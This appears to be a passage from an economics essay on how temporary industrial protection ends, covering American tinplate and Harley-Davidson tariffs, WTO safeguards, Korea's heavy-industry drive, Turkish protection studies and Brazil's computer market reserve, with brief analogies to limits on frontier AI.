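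Irwin then estimated how the chance of any American production in a given year depended on the tariff, the extra cost of American iron, Welsh profit margins and the size of the American market. By these estimates, if the duty had stayed at 1 cent, the chance of American production would have crossed 50% repeatedly between 1898 and 1902, and production would have been close to certain after 1903. The McKinley duty therefore brought the industry forward by about a decade. With no duty on tinplate, the industry would have started around 1908. With iron at the British price, it would have existed for most of the late nineteenth century.

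These dates are approximate. The model uses 45 annual observations, in which American firms entered the business twice and left it once. It also takes Welsh margins as given, although the American duty may have reduced them. In a simpler version that omits those margins, American firms would have entered in about 1895 to 1897 without the McKinley duty, so the tariff would have contributed even less.

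To find out whether the head start was worth its price, Irwin added up the tariff's effects on producers' profits, buyers' costs and customs revenue from 1891 to 1900, compared with keeping the 1-cent duty. The total was negative in every version, so tinplate failed the Bastable test. By 1900 the country had lost between about $10 million and $30 million in 1891 dollars, depending on the discount rate and on what Welsh tinplate would have cost without the tariff. The industry's entire output in 1899 sold for about $32 million. Irwin calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, but it left out the purchases that buyers gave up because of the higher price, a usual cost of tariffs that would have made the loss larger.

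A smaller duty might have passed. Irwin estimates that a tinplate duty of about 50% would have offset the handicap when the iron tariff was 75%, but about 7% would have been enough once the iron tariff was down to 10%. The ideal duty would therefore have shrunk through the 1890s as American iron became cheaper. The actual duty was a fixed sum per pound, which rises as a percentage of the price when tinplate gets cheaper. A duty of 2.2 cents a pound is 73% at a price of $3.00 per hundred pounds and 83% at $2.65, the average price of British tinplate in the 1890s.

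The result depends heavily on how little American firms had to learn. Irwin contrasts it with a 1994 study of steel rails by Keith Head, who found that without a tariff the United States would not have made steel rails until almost 1913. Head assumed that American firms learned from one another but not from British ones, which makes a late start very hard to overcome. Irwin doubts this assumption because many heads of the American iron industry had trained in British works. Even so, the rail makers survived after their duty was reduced in stages and eventually removed, and they went on to export. Their record counts against Haberler's claim that the time to remove a tariff never comes.

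Tinplate was one of the best candidates for a successful American infant-industry tariff, so its failure on cost is informative. The Cato Institute's *Did Tariffs Make American Manufacturing Great* reports broader research that compared American industries and found no evidence that higher tariffs raised output per worker, and some indication that they lowered it. That research concerns tariffs in general, however, and an average across industries can hide a few in which protection worked.

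### Harley-Davidson's five-year schedule

Harley-Davidson dates from 1903, according to the consultancy Strategos, and by the early 1980s it was in trouble and the last American motorcycle maker of any size. The trade textbook from Macmillan uses it as an example of infant-industry protection, but the company had been making motorcycles for eighty years. Its case is therefore useful for studying how a planned end to protection works, but of little use for judging whether protection helps a young industry mature.

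Harley-Davidson petitioned in 1982 under the escape clause, a US law that allows temporary relief (now called a safeguard) from imports that seriously injure a domestic industry or threaten to. Reagan generally spoke up for free trade, but he gave in to pressure from Harley, according to the R Street Institute's *Lessons From a Previous Trade War*. From April 1983, the US charged an extra duty on imported motorcycles with engines above 700 cc, on top of the ordinary 4.4%. The extra duty was 45% in the first year, then 35%, 20%, 15% and 10% in the next four.

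Japanese manufacturers responded by building smaller engines. Hagerty's *When Uncle Sam targeted import bikes to save Harley-Davidson* describes motorcycles with a "700" badge that look identical to earlier or later models with a "750" badge. The manufacturers also made more motorcycles in the United States, where the tariff did not apply, and this may have cost Harley a good deal of profit. Any rule with a numerical threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it, and a limit on AI training above a stated amount of compute would probably lead developers to design models that use slightly less.

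According to Strategos, Harley was still hours from bankruptcy in 1985, about halfway through the tariff's term. A sympathetic investor rescued it, and the company recovered with the help of lean manufacturing, a method of running factories with less stock and waste. By 1987 it was profitable enough to ask for an early end to the tariff, a request that Fox Business recalls in *33 Years Ago, Tariffs Saved Harley-Davidson Inc*. The government ended the tariff later that year, some months before it was due to expire in April 1988.

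In March 1987, Harley asked for its tariff protection to end early, which is unusual for a protected firm. It gave up little by doing so, because the tariff had been falling on a schedule and only a final year at 10% remained. Had the tariff still been 45%, the same request would have meant giving up far more, and it would have given outsiders better evidence of the firm's strength. The early end also brought the company excellent publicity.

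The tariff may also have helped Harley little from the start. Kitano and Ohashi (2009), in *Did US safeguards resuscitate Harley-Davidson in the 1980s?*, estimated how buyers chose among motorcycles and how makers set their prices, and then simulated the market without the tariff. They found that the tariff accounted for only a fraction of the dramatic recovery in Harley's sales while it was in force, because buyers saw Harleys and large Japanese motorcycles as poor substitutes for each other. For example, if the tariff had put 10,000 people off buying a Japanese motorcycle and one in twenty of them had bought a Harley instead, Harley would have gained only 500 sales.

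This kind of simulation measures the tariff's effect on sales better than its effect on the firm's decisions. In an earlier version of the paper, Kitano and Ohashi accepted that protection must have added to Harley's profits from innovation. The prospect of those profits, or knowing that the tariff would shrink every year, could have pushed the managers to modernize sooner. But the firm also had to satisfy its lenders and repair a damaged product, and either would have been reason enough to modernize. Some of its trouble also had little to do with imports. RevZilla's *Motorcycle tariffs and Harley-Davidson* (2018) describes a drastic fall in motorcycle sales in those years, which commentators blamed largely on the changing tastes of young adults.

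The planned end of the motorcycle tariff therefore held, but there was little pressure to extend it. Nobody knows whether it would have held if Harley had still been close to bankruptcy in 1988. In Tornell's model of failed removal, a firm in that position gets its protection renewed, and the law at the time allowed the President to extend the tariff.

A declining schedule still has advantages over a single deadline. Each cut takes effect unless somebody acts to stop it, and no single cut is large enough to close a factory that could survive the next one. The schedule also produces evidence, because a firm that copes with the fall from 35% to 20% gives some evidence of how it would do at 15%. Limits on frontier AI could ease in steps for the same reason, with each step giving testers experience before the next. That would work only if problems showed up between steps and officials could reverse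 a step that went badly. Unlike a tariff cut, the publication of a model's weights (the numbers that make it run) can't be reversed once people have copied them.

### The limits in today's trade rules

The World Trade Organization, founded in 1995, makes much of the motorcycle tariff's design a general requirement in its agreement on safeguards, which are temporary restrictions on imports. According to the Commonwealth's guide to the rules, the main purpose of a safeguard is to give an industry time to prepare for the competition it will face afterwards. Japan's trade ministry, METI, explains in a summary of the agreement that a safeguard may last up to four years at first and eight years in total. If it lasts more than a year, the government must ease it progressively. If it lasts more than three, the government must also review it at mid-term. Once it ends, the government may not impose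 another safeguard on the same product for as long as the first one lasted, with a minimum wait of two years.

Developing countries may keep a measure in place for up to ten years, according to the International Trade Administration's *Trade Guide*, though apparently no government has ever notified the WTO of a measure that used the extra time. To extend a measure beyond its first period, any country needs evidence that the industry is adjusting and still needs help, and it may not make the measure stricter during the extension. As with tinplate, an industry can earn more time by making progress, but under these rules protection falls during the extension and has a final time limit.

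| | Tinplate, 1890 | Motorcycles, 1983 | WTO safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of protection | Fixed at 2.2 cents a pound | Extra duty falls from 45% to 10% | Must fall if it lasts over a year |
| Planned end | 1897, but only if output missed its target | April 1988 | After four years, or eight with an extension |
| If the industry recovers or grows | Duty continues indefinitely | Duty ends on schedule, or earlier at the firm's request | Mid-term review can speed up removal |
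| If the industry stays weak | Duty lapses | Duty ends unless the President extends it | Extension possible if the industry is adjusting |

Neither American tariff would fit present WTO rules exactly. The motorcycle schedule would need an extension for its fifth year. The tinplate duty would not qualify as a safeguard, because there was almost no existing industry for imports to injure. The Commonwealth's *Safeguard actions for economic development purposes* explains that WTO rules have a separate route for infant industries in developing countries, with strict conditions and, ordinarily, prior approval from the WTO.

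The WTO limits also have outside enforcement, which the tinplate clause lacked. In 1890 Congress made a promise about its own future conduct, and a later Congress could replace it with an ordinary vote. Today, if a government keeps a safeguard too long, exporting countries can complain and seek compensation, and they may retaliate if they do not get it. They generally have to wait three years before retaliating against a safeguard that follows a real rise in imports, so a short measure carries less risk of retaliation.

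Governments can still avoid a strict limit by choosing another instrument. The older trade rules allowed safeguards, but governments used them infrequently. According to the WTO's account of the Agreement on Safeguards, some preferred to press exporters into "voluntary" restraints on products such as cars, steel and semiconductors. The agreement therefore had to ban these restraints when it set an end date for safeguards.

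## South Korea and Turkey: protection with and without performance conditions

American tinplate makers in the 1890s could keep their protective duty by producing enough, whatever their costs. In the 1970s the South Korean government set a harder condition for the industries it supported, that they sell abroad. Turkey protected its manufacturers in the same period, mostly by restricting imports and without a comparable condition.

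### The heavy and chemical industry drive

The Korean programme began as defence policy. In 1969 President Nixon declared that the United States would no longer give its Asian allies direct military support. South Korea had no arms industry, while North Korea had spent the 1960s building one. In January 1973 President Park Chung-hee's government launched the heavy and chemical industry drive, which targeted steel, nonferrous metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. The planners thought the country could not yet make advanced weapons but could learn to make the materials and parts for them.

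In 1969 the World Bank and the US Export-Import Bank blocked an early South Korean steel mill, and the World Bank concluded that Korea "had no comparative advantage in the production of steel". *Manufacturing Revolutions* (Lane 2025), the most detailed statistical study of the country's industrial drive, treats these refusals as evidence that the industries would not have grown quickly by themselves.

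The main instrument was cheap credit. Subsidized "policy loans" made up half of all domestic credit, and their interest rates averaged 5 percentage points below those of ordinary loans. Firms in the favoured industries could also choose between a five-year tax holiday, a tax credit of 8% on machinery, and faster write-offs for new equipment. Many paid little or no duty on imported materials and machines.

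Import protection mattered less than the drive's reputation suggests. Lane found that tariffs and quotas protected the targeted industries' own products less, on average, than those of other industries, although protection for the targeted industries also fell more slowly. The Korean programme was therefore closer to the subsidy that Melitz ranks first than to a classic infant-industry tariff. It was an imperfect form of that subsidy, because a firm gets a cheap loan for buying machines whether or not it learns to use them well.

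Korean officials measured success by exports. Before 1973 Korea already had at least 38 kinds of export incentive, which officials applied almost uniformly across industries. The drive added targets for particular sectors. Park's announcement, quoted in the Korea Economic Institute's *Industrial Policy*, set a goal of $10 billion in annual exports by the early 1980s, and planners wanted heavy and chemical products to make up half of all exports by 1980. Officials also judged individual firms by their export results.

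The drive ended because Park was assassinated in 1979. The new government, also authoritarian, abolished the special interest rates on policy loans, aligned the tax treatment of favoured and other industries, and opened the country further to trade. Banking reforms followed in 1981 and 1983. None of this was on a schedule, and the industries had not yet reached their export target, which they passed only by 1983. A firm holding back in the hope of further support, like the one in Tornell's model, could hardly have planned for the assassination. Support was probably easier to end because the programme had come from the country's leadership. Lane finds that defence strategy, not lobbying by heavy industry, determined which sectors received support.

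### What the targeted industries gained

Lane compared targeted and other manufacturing industries before, during and after the drive, using 1972 as the base year. He used difference-in-differences, which estimates what would have happened without the policy from the change in the other industries. If targeted output tripled while other output grew by half, for example, the policy's estimated effect would be a doubling of targeted output relative to the rest. The more detailed data cover 278 industries from 1970 to 1986, about 100 of them targeted.

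By this measure the drive raised output in the targeted industries by 128% relative to the others. With broader industry categories and data going back to 1967, Lane's estimates imply a gain of about 77%. Output per worker rose by roughly 14% to 17%, and prices fell by almost 10% relative to those of other industries.

The export results bear more directly on the Mill test. Lane used an index of "revealed comparative advantage", which divides a product's share of Korean exports by its share of world exports. If steel makes up 6% of Korea's exports and 4% of the world's, its index is 1.5, and anything above 1 counts as an advantage. Before 1973 the targeted industries averaged 0.4 and the others 1.27. The drive made a targeted product about 11 percentage points more likely to exceed 1. Much of this improvement came after 1979, when the government had already withdrawn most of the special support,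 so the industries as a group did not need the full programme to keep exporting. Policy loans did continue, though in smaller amounts and a different form.

Industries that bought from the targeted ones also grew faster. Each additional percentage point of reliance on targeted inputs was associated with about 4.4% more output after 1973. Prices in the buying industries also fell, though the decline may have begun before the drive. Lane found no similar benefit for industries that sold to the targeted ones.

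*The Long-Term Effects of Industrial Policy* (Choi and Levchenko, 2021) followed individual firms instead, using historical records of the subsidies each one received. For 30 years after the subsidies ended, subsidized firms grew faster than firms that had never received one. Choi and Levchenko then fitted a model of the economy to these data, in which firms learn by producing and have trouble borrowing. Using the model, they estimate that South Korea's welfare would have been 3–4% lower without the drive. On this estimate, the drive passes the Bastable test, which tinplate failed. But most of the gain in the model comes from learning by doing, so the result is only as reliable as the estimate of how much firms learned.

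In Lane's data on targeted industries after 1979, a plant's material costs per unit were about 5% lower for each doubling of its own cumulative output, but less than 1% lower for each doubling of the whole industry's. These are correlations, and they miss the early years, when plants may have learned fastest. Still, they suggest that plants kept most of what they learned, so the targeted industries only weakly pass the Kemp test.

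The programme could still be justified on other grounds. Panagariya's widget maker could borrow from a bank, whereas lenders had looked at a Korean steel project and refused to finance it. If those lenders were wrong, directed credit corrected a capital-market failure and would have been worth providing even if no plant learned from another.

### Selection, waste and debt

The planners may have chosen industries that were about to grow anyway, since they had borrowed parts of the programme from Japan's plan for 1958–1968 and so had a good idea of where a country like theirs might go next. Lane's main reply is that targeted and other industries had grown at similar rates from 1967 to 1972. Lane also compared Korea with other countries at a similar level of development and found that Korea's targeted products were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to gain a comparative advantage. This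 makes it unlikely that heavy industry was growing everywhere. It does not rule out a cause specific to Korean heavy industry after 1972, such as military orders, which the same security crisis might have increased without any cheap loans.

The cost of the drive is harder to establish. Lane does not account for it or estimate the drive's effect on the economy as a whole. Investment in other industries did not fall during the drive, which rebuts the simplest form of the complaint that heavy industry deprived them of money. But that investment might have risen faster if half the country's credit had not been reserved for government purposes.

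There is also evidence of waste inside the favoured industries. Kim, Lee and Shin, in *The Plant-Level View of an Industrial Policy*, found that productivity grew faster at plants in targeted industries and regions than at plants elsewhere, but that resources became less efficiently allocated among the targeted plants. The second effect can cancel the first. Suppose two plants have equal amounts of capital, and one produces 100 per unit of capital while the other produces 60, for an average of 80. Both then improve by 10%, to 110 and 66. If cheap loans have meanwhile left the weaker plant with four-fifths of the capital, the average falls to about 75. The National Bureau of Economic Research summarised this research in *South Korea's Industrial Policy*, subtitled "Growth with Inefficiency".

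Lane found smaller gains in efficiency than in output. From 1980 to 1986, plants in targeted industries were between 0% and 6% more productive than others after accounting for all their inputs, and the difference was not statistically significant under two of the five methods. Much of the extra output evidently came from extra machines, materials and workers.

Directed credit also creates a problem that a tariff does not, because the loans are still outstanding when the government wants to end its support. A firm might owe state-controlled banks 100 billion won at an interest rate 5 percentage points below the ordinary one. Ending the discount would save 5 billion won a year, but if the firm then went bankrupt, the banks could lose most of the 100 billion. The more a government has lent, the more it could lose by carrying out a threat to stop lending. A full account of the Korean drive would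 include any loans the banks later wrote off or rolled over, and Lane's estimates of output and exports do not capture those losses.

### The test on Turkish data

An older and simpler test comes from Turkey. In *An empirical test of the infant industry argument* (1982), Krueger and Tuncer reasoned that if a government protects industries because they are learning, costs in those industries should fall faster than elsewhere. They compared the growth of output per unit of input (labour, capital and materials) in more and less protected Turkish industries between 1963 and 1976.

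Krueger and Tuncer needed a better measure of protection than the tariff on the finished product. Suppose a radio sells for $100 on the world market and contains $60 of imported parts. A 20% tariff on radios, with none on parts, lets a domestic producer charge $120, so the amount left for its own work rises from $40 to $60, an "effective" rate of protection of 50%. They calculated two versions of this rate, along with a measure of the domestic resources an industry uses to earn or save a dollar of foreign exchange.

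They found no systematic tendency for the more protected firms or industries to improve faster, and concluded that protection had not produced the growth needed to justify it. As Xu points out, they allowed that Turkey might still have had real infant industries that would have grown quickly under different incentives. Turkey's actual incentives were poor because import controls limited competition among domestic firms as well as from abroad. Firms often needed scarce imported inputs to expand, so efficient producers could not easily take business from inefficient ones.

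Twelve years later, Ann Harrison went back to the same data and got a different answer. Krueger and Tuncer had presented their figures without any statistical tests. Harrison ran simple correlations and found that productivity had grown faster in the more protected industries, a statistically significant relationship.

The reversal depends partly on a few unusual industries. *An Empirical Test of the Infant Industry Argument* (2011), a blog summary of Harrison's comment, explains that rubber had both the highest protection and the highest productivity growth, so it could have produced the positive result almost alone. Petroleum, by contrast, had very high protection by one measure but by far the worst productivity performance. Harrison repeated the tests with and without these two industries and a third outlier, clothing and footwear, and found a positive correlation in four cases out of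 six. The difference in average growth between protected and other private industries was significant only without the outliers, but when state-owned plants were included, it was significant either way.

Harrison's result undermines the claim that Turkish protection did nothing for productivity, but it does not show that protection caused the improvement, because officials may have protected industries that already looked promising. Any gain also seems to have been short-lived, because Turkish productivity growth declined over the period.

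Neither version of the test shows whether the industries caught up with foreign producers. An industry whose costs start 50% above the world level needs about 14 years to catch up if it improves 3 percentage points a year faster than its foreign rivals, and about 41 years if it improves 1 point faster. Krueger and Tuncer compare Turkish industries with one another over 13 years, so an industry could do well in their comparison while falling further behind the rest of the world. In a 2010 review, Harrison and Rodríguez-Clare stress that very few studies have checked whether protected industries pass either the Mill or the Bastable test, and that faster growth alone does not show that protection was worthwhile.

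Dani Rodrik has a more basic objection to tests of this kind. Suppose that all industries would grow at 6% a year if markets worked properly, but obstacles such as missing credit hold one of them to 3%. A sensible government would help that industry. If the help raises its growth to 4%, the policy has succeeded, but a researcher would find that the supported industry grew more slowly than the rest. Harrison and Rodríguez-Clare accept that this could happen with some industrial policies. They do not think the objection defends infant-industry protection against such tests, because that protection assumes the industry will learn quickly. They would also expect even Rodrik's slow industries to show growth eventually if the policy worked.

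They see a larger problem in assuming that governments set tariffs to protect infant industries. Governments often use tariffs to protect declining or well-connected industries, or to raise revenue. A comparison across a country's whole tariff schedule therefore provides little evidence of what would happen if a government protected only industries that were likely to learn.

Lane cites a 1996 study by Jong-Wha Lee that made the same kind of comparison for South Korea and found a negative relationship between protection and productivity across industries. Judged by these simple correlations alone, Harrison's Turkey would look more successful than Lee's Korea. The usual contrast between the two countries therefore depends partly on the method and partly on the policy instrument studied, since Lane examined a package built around credit while the correlations concern import barriers. The two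 countries differed in so many ways that comparing them cannot show how much the export condition itself contributed.

### Why exports made a useful condition

There are still good reasons to think an export condition helped. A firm that wants to keep its support can misreport its costs, but it has much less control over its exports. Foreign buyers can choose another supplier and have no interest in Korean industrial policy, and the importing country's customs officers keep their own records. Foreign customers judged Korean steel by deciding whether to buy it, and a similar outside judgement may be hard to find for AI safety.

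Firms also had reason to meet the condition because missing it could be expensive. Where the state directs half of all credit, a firm that loses official favour may have nowhere else to borrow. The older, general export incentives had the further advantage that firms qualified for them by exporting, so a firm that stopped exporting lost them without a minister having to decide to punish it.

Exports are harder to fake than reported costs, but a firm can use profits from a protected home market to sell abroad at a loss. Suppose a steelmaker's cost is $100 a tonne and the world price is $80. If protection lets it sell 1,000 tonnes at home for $120 each, it earns a $20,000 profit there, enough to cover its loss on another 1,000 tonnes sold abroad. Its export record would match that of a firm whose costs are $80. Korea protected its targeted products relatively lightly, which would have made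 this practice less profitable. But low-interest credit could also cover the export losses, since a loan of $400,000 at 5 percentage points below the ordinary rate is worth $20,000 a year.

For this reason, exports that continue after support has fallen are much better evidence of maturity than exports during the programme. They also take longer to appear. The Korean industries' advantage in world markets was still emerging in 1979. If the government had ended all support for industries without that advantage by then, it might have given up on some that were about to succeed. A target for export growth would have been easier to meet early on, but also easier to meet with subsidized sales.

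Even real export success does not show whether an industry passes the Bastable test. Harrison and Rodríguez-Clare describe a simulation by Richard Baldwin and Paul Krugman in which Japan's semiconductor industry could not have become a global competitor without a protected home market. The industry passed the Mill test, but Japanese consumers paid more for its success than it was worth. A 2003 study of Danish wind power subsidies found that producers learned quickly and came to dominate the world market, and that the benefits, including environmental ones, exceeded the costs.

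It is also uncertain how often the Korean government carried out its threat to withdraw support from firms that exported too little. Lane's data for the years of the drive cover whole industries, so they cannot show whether a particular firm missed its target and lost its loans. Choi and Levchenko's subsidy records could help answer this if someone matched them with firms' export targets. Finding that few firms were punished would not prove the threat was empty, because a government rarely has to punish firms that believe it will.

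The military purpose of the drive could have either strengthened or weakened the government's enforcement of performance conditions. A government that expected to need its own weapons had a strong reason to insist on steel and machinery good enough to export, since poor materials had already spoiled its early attempts to make arms. But it would also have found it hard to let an important steelmaker close.

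## Brazil's reserved computer market, 1984 to 1992

Brazil tried to build a computer industry that sold almost entirely at home, whereas South Korea judged its heavy industries by their exports. From 1984, a Brazilian federal law limited foreign competition for a stated period of eight years. This is the closest historical case of a government temporarily restricting access to compute, although the aim was to help local manufacturers, not to improve safety.

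### What the law reserved

The policy began before the 1984 law. In the early 1970s, a group of engineers in the federal government wanted Brazil to design its own minicomputers, which were smaller and cheaper than mainframes. The navy supported them because it did not want to depend on foreign electronics. The engineers' agency used its control over imported components to favour Brazilian firms, as the legal scholar Eros Grau recounts in *A Reserva de Mercado, no Brasil, para a Produção de Bens*. The protection later spread to microcomputers, but foreign companies such as IBM could still make mainframes in Brazil.

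Congress gave the policy a legal basis in October 1984 with Law 7.232, which appears in the Ministério da Ciência e Tecnologia's collection of computer laws, *Tecnologia da Informação* (2005). A government agency, the Special Secretariat for Informatics, reviewed imports for eight years and decided who could make computers in Brazil. To count as a national firm, a company had to be under the permanent control of Brazilian residents or public bodies. These owners had to control the company's technology and hold all its voting shares and at least 70% of its capital. Grau points out that a Brazilian-owned company without control of its technology would not qualify.

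The eight-year limit covered only imports. Restrictions on production and sale were to be "transitory", lasting until national firms could compete internationally. This was an exit condition, but the law did not define competitiveness or require anyone to certify it. The US Trade Representative's office noted in a memo, *Brazilian Informatics Section 301* (1986), that the reserve had no provision for ending its restrictions on investment.

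The law's export requirement applied to the wrong firms. Foreign-controlled companies had to present an export plan to get an exception to the reserve, but national firms had no such general duty. According to *Brazil Meets the Global Challenge* (Tigre and Botelho, 1999), IBM and Unisys, both foreign mainframe makers, did most of the exporting. Brazil's own computer makers therefore never faced the outside judgement that Korean steelmakers did.

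### Improving while falling behind

Computers improved so quickly in the 1980s that comparing average prices would mean little. Luzio and Greenstein (1995), in *Measuring the Performance of a Protected Infant Industry*, used a hedonic method, which estimates how much each feature of a product adds to its price. They collected about 2,500 prices for 513 Brazilian models from newspaper price lists covering October 1984 to July 1992. They estimated that doubling a computer's memory raised its price by about 28%. The fall in price over time that remains after adjusting for such differences is a measure of technical progress. A 1993 working paper of the same title describes the calculations.

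They then used an American study of the same kind to estimate what the average Brazilian computer of 1984 would have cost in the United States. The comparison was unusually direct because Brazilian firms copied American designs, mostly the IBM PC and the Apple.

The quality-adjusted dollar price of Brazilian computers fell by about 4.6% a quarter, or 17% a year, between 1984 and 1990. Progress was rapid, but slower than at the foreign frontier. In 1985 a Brazilian buyer got roughly what an American had got for the same money in mid-1981. By 1990 the lag had grown to more than five years.

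A large market share is weak evidence that a policy is succeeding when the law keeps competitors out. Brazil's policy appeared to be working if judged only by costs or market share. In *Perspectivas da indústria brasileira de computadores* (1986), the economist Paulo Tigre called it successful and noted that national firms held about half of the Brazilian market, a share exceeded only in the United States and Japan. An agency's yearly reports of progress in AI safety testing could mislead in the same way unless they also showed how far the testers were behind the newest models.

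The size of the price gap is less certain than its existence. Luzio and Greenstein put the Brazilian premium at 70% to 100%, but the yearly ratios behind their cost estimate imply 87% in 1984 and only about 18% to 27% in 1987 and 1988. Official exchange rates distort some of these comparisons. Tigre and Botelho cite an estimate that Brazilian microcomputers cost only 15% more than British and French ones in 1989. The Christian Science Monitor's *Foreign Firms Flood Market, Making Local Industry Reel* put Brazilian prices at four to five times American ones, including taxes.

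Luzio and Greenstein estimated the loss to buyers by comparing Brazilian prices with American ones. In 1984, for example, buyers spent about $127 million on legal Brazilian microcomputers. At American prices, the same machines would have cost 47% less, saving buyers $59 million. People would also have bought more computers at those prices, which adds about $21 million to the estimated loss, for a total of $80 million. For 1984 to 1988, the working paper's total is $716 million, or 33% of spending. The published version lowers the share to nearly 20%.

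Part of that money went to Brazilian manufacturers, so the country as a whole lost less than the buyers did. Luzio and Greenstein had no data on manufacturers' costs, so they could not calculate a net loss, as Irwin did for tinplate. Still, few of the protected computer makers survived to provide the later gains that the Bastable test requires.

### Who paid for the reserve

Large companies and public agencies were easy targets for enforcement raids, so they had to buy Brazilian computers. Most individual buyers apparently turned to smugglers, who sold better machines, though buyers had to find an illegal repair service if one broke. By some estimates, smuggled machines made up 65% of the PC market by 1991.

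The cost then spread to industries that used computers. Luzio and Greenstein write that by the end of the 1980s, many Brazilians thought the law held back productivity in exporting industries, particularly those that used computer-controlled machine tools, such as car manufacturing. Their estimate of buyers' losses leaves out these effects, which is one reason they consider it a minimum.

Engineers and scientists had trouble getting workstations, which were more powerful than ordinary desktop computers. Jecel Assumpcao, an engineer at the University of São Paulo, recalls in *Brazil's "Reserved Market" Policy* that foreign workstations began to appear in 1988, after the government waived the law because there were no local alternatives. The waiver reduced the harm, but only after users had gone without workstations. It does not show how much research the delay prevented.

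The reserve raised costs even for the firms it protected, because they had to use Brazilian components where these existed, and basic parts cost two to five times the world price. American tinplate makers had the same problem with expensive iron. According to Seward, in *The Trajectory of Brazilian State Autonomy IV*, companies that did serious research often lost out to competitors that smuggled components or copied foreign technology. The reserve therefore did little to reward the learning that was supposed to justify it.

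The Secretariat also restricted software, refusing to let Microsoft license its MS-DOS operating system because a Brazilian company, Scopus, made something similar. The Los Angeles Times' *Will Keep Computer Import Limits--Brazil* reported that the Brazilian program resembled version 3.0, which newer versions had already replaced abroad. The refusal therefore kept out a newer version of MS-DOS to protect a local substitute for an old one.

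Brazil restricted small computers and left the largest ones comparatively open, whereas a limit on frontier AI would probably restrict the largest training runs and leave ordinary computing alone. Few developers would be directly affected, and they would be as easy to inspect as Brazil's large buyers were. People who could have used better models would be affected indirectly, and their loss would be as hard to measure as the productivity that Brazilian exporters lost. The exporters could at least complain to their own government, but much of the burden of limits on chip sales to China falls on foreign buyers.

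### How the reserve ended

The United States opened a case against Brazil in September 1985 under Section 301, a law that allows retaliation against unfair trade practices. American officials estimated that the restrictions cost US companies between $337 million and $452 million a year in sales. They asked Brazil to promise not to renew the reserve after 1992. Brazil answered that President José Sarney's government did not intend to renew it, but openly acknowledged the problem of time inconsistency by adding that Sarney could not bind future presidents or Congress.

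The American computer industry was cautious about the case because several companies had large investments in Brazil and feared counter-retaliation. After the MS-DOS decision, President Reagan announced tariffs to offset an estimated $105 million in lost sales (Reagan Library, 1987). The next year the U.S. government postponed them while it watched how Brazil applied a new software law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Postpones Curbs on Trade With Brazil*. American pressure may have made renewal less attractive, but it did not end the reserve immediately.

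Support was weakening at home too. Colonel Edison Dytz, an architect of the 1984 law and a former head of the Secretariat, began to criticize the policy harshly in early 1987, after starting a computer consulting firm. Fernando Collor, who became president in 1990, had promised during his campaign to phase out the protection by the end of 1992. Tech Monitor reported that his government lifted most of the import bans early but kept those on personal computers and cheap peripherals until October 1992.

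The import controls would have lapsed without any action by Congress. The restrictions on production had no end date, so Congress had to repeal them, which it did in a law of October 1991, with effect from October 29, 1992. Because the sunset clause covered only the import controls, the production restrictions would have stayed in force if Congress had been deadlocked.

Brazilian firms cut prices and dropped inefficient products before the deadline, and their lag behind the United States shrank to about four years. Quality-adjusted prices in dollars fell by 15% a quarter after 1990, more than three times as fast as before. This fits Tornell's account of firms that improve only when they expect protection to end. However, in Luzio and Greenstein's other price series the decline sped up much less, from 6.6% to 9.4% a quarter. The economy also shrank by 4% in 1990, according to Country Studies,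 and weak demand would have pushed prices down anyway.

Luzio and Greenstein also report that buyers delayed purchases because they hoped to get imports soon. Their production figures only partly support this. Brazilian microcomputer production rose slightly in 1990, from about 92,000 to 99,000 units, while its inflation-adjusted value fell by 14%. If buyers did wait, the end date reduced the industry's income just when it needed money to prepare for competition.

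Brazil had more than 60 computer hardware firms in the early 1990s. Most of the Brazilian-owned ones then disappeared, sold out to foreign companies, or moved into services and distribution. The best-known survivors, Itautec, SID and Procomp, had grown by supplying Brazilian banks, which automated early because of high inflation. These firms knew what the banks needed. Itautec was still the country's second-largest computer company in the late 1990s, behind IBM, so a few firms passed the Mill test. Itautec and SID also belonged to large conglomerates, which may have helped them survive.

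Melitz's point about close substitutes may explain why banking equipment did better than PCs. Brazilian PCs were copies of machines that people could otherwise have imported, while systems designed for Brazilian banks had few foreign equivalents.

Tigre and Botelho give a more favourable account of the reserve's lasting effects. Tens of thousands of engineers had worked in research and development under it, and many later worked in Internet businesses. They think these skills helped the Internet spread quickly in Brazil. This is the kind of spillover the Kemp test requires, and a study of PC prices would not measure it. But the spillover does not show that Brazil needed to reserve its computer market to train the engineers, since it could have paid for training and research directly.

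### Tax incentives after 1991

The 1991 law that repealed the production restrictions also exempted computer manufacturers from the federal tax on manufactured goods, which reduced their final production cost by about 15%. In return, they had to invest 5% of their revenue from computer products in research and development and carry out certain production steps in Brazil. Foreign-owned firms could qualify, so the policy now favoured production in Brazil more than Brazilian ownership. By 1997, 248 firms had benefited.

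The tax waiver was due to end in 1999. Tigre and Botelho describe an extension that year that would have reduced it from 100% to 57% by 2013. A law of December 2004 instead set the general tax cut at 80% until 2014, then at 75% and 70%, with an end date of 2019. Each version had an end date and a declining schedule, like the Harley-Davidson tariff, but Congress kept changing the schedule before it was complete.

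In December 2019 Congress replaced the tax cuts with financial credits based on firms' spending on research and development. Matos (2024) attributes the change to World Trade Organization rulings. Outside enforcement thus changed the form of the support but did not end it. The credits were to run until the end of 2029, but Congress amended the law in 2024, and its main clause no longer includes that date (Câmara dos Deputados, *Lei nº 13.969, de 26 de dezembro de 2019*, 2019). CRCMA, an accountants' council, reported that the 2024 amendments kept the incentives in place until 2029 and that President Lula had vetoed an automatic extension to 2073. At the time of the report, Congress still had to consider the veto.

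| Start | Form of support | Planned end | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Import controls | 1992 | Ended on time, and earlier for many products |
| 1991 | Full tax waiver | 1999 | Congress extended it |
| 1999 | Waiver shrinking to 57% | 2013 | Congress set a slower reduction in 2004 |
| 2004 | Tax cut shrinking from 80% to 70% | 2019 | Credits replaced it |
| 2019 | Research credits | 2029 | Congress removed the date from the main clause in 2024 |

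The restriction on access to computers ended in 1992, although tariffs of 35% remained. The government continued to support manufacturers through tax waivers, which were much less harmful to buyers. A waiver tends to lower the price of a Brazilian computer, while an import ban raises it. The cost to taxpayers is also easier to see. Tax exemptions in computer-related programmes came to about R$600 million in 1997, whereas Luzio and Greenstein had to reconstruct the cost of the reserve from old newspapers.

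The replacement policy had no strict test of success either. Firms qualified by investing in research and assembling products in Brazil, whether or not they could compete abroad. In 1997 the industry still exported only 4% of its output. Tigre and Botelho report that much of the research consisted of adapting imported designs to local needs.

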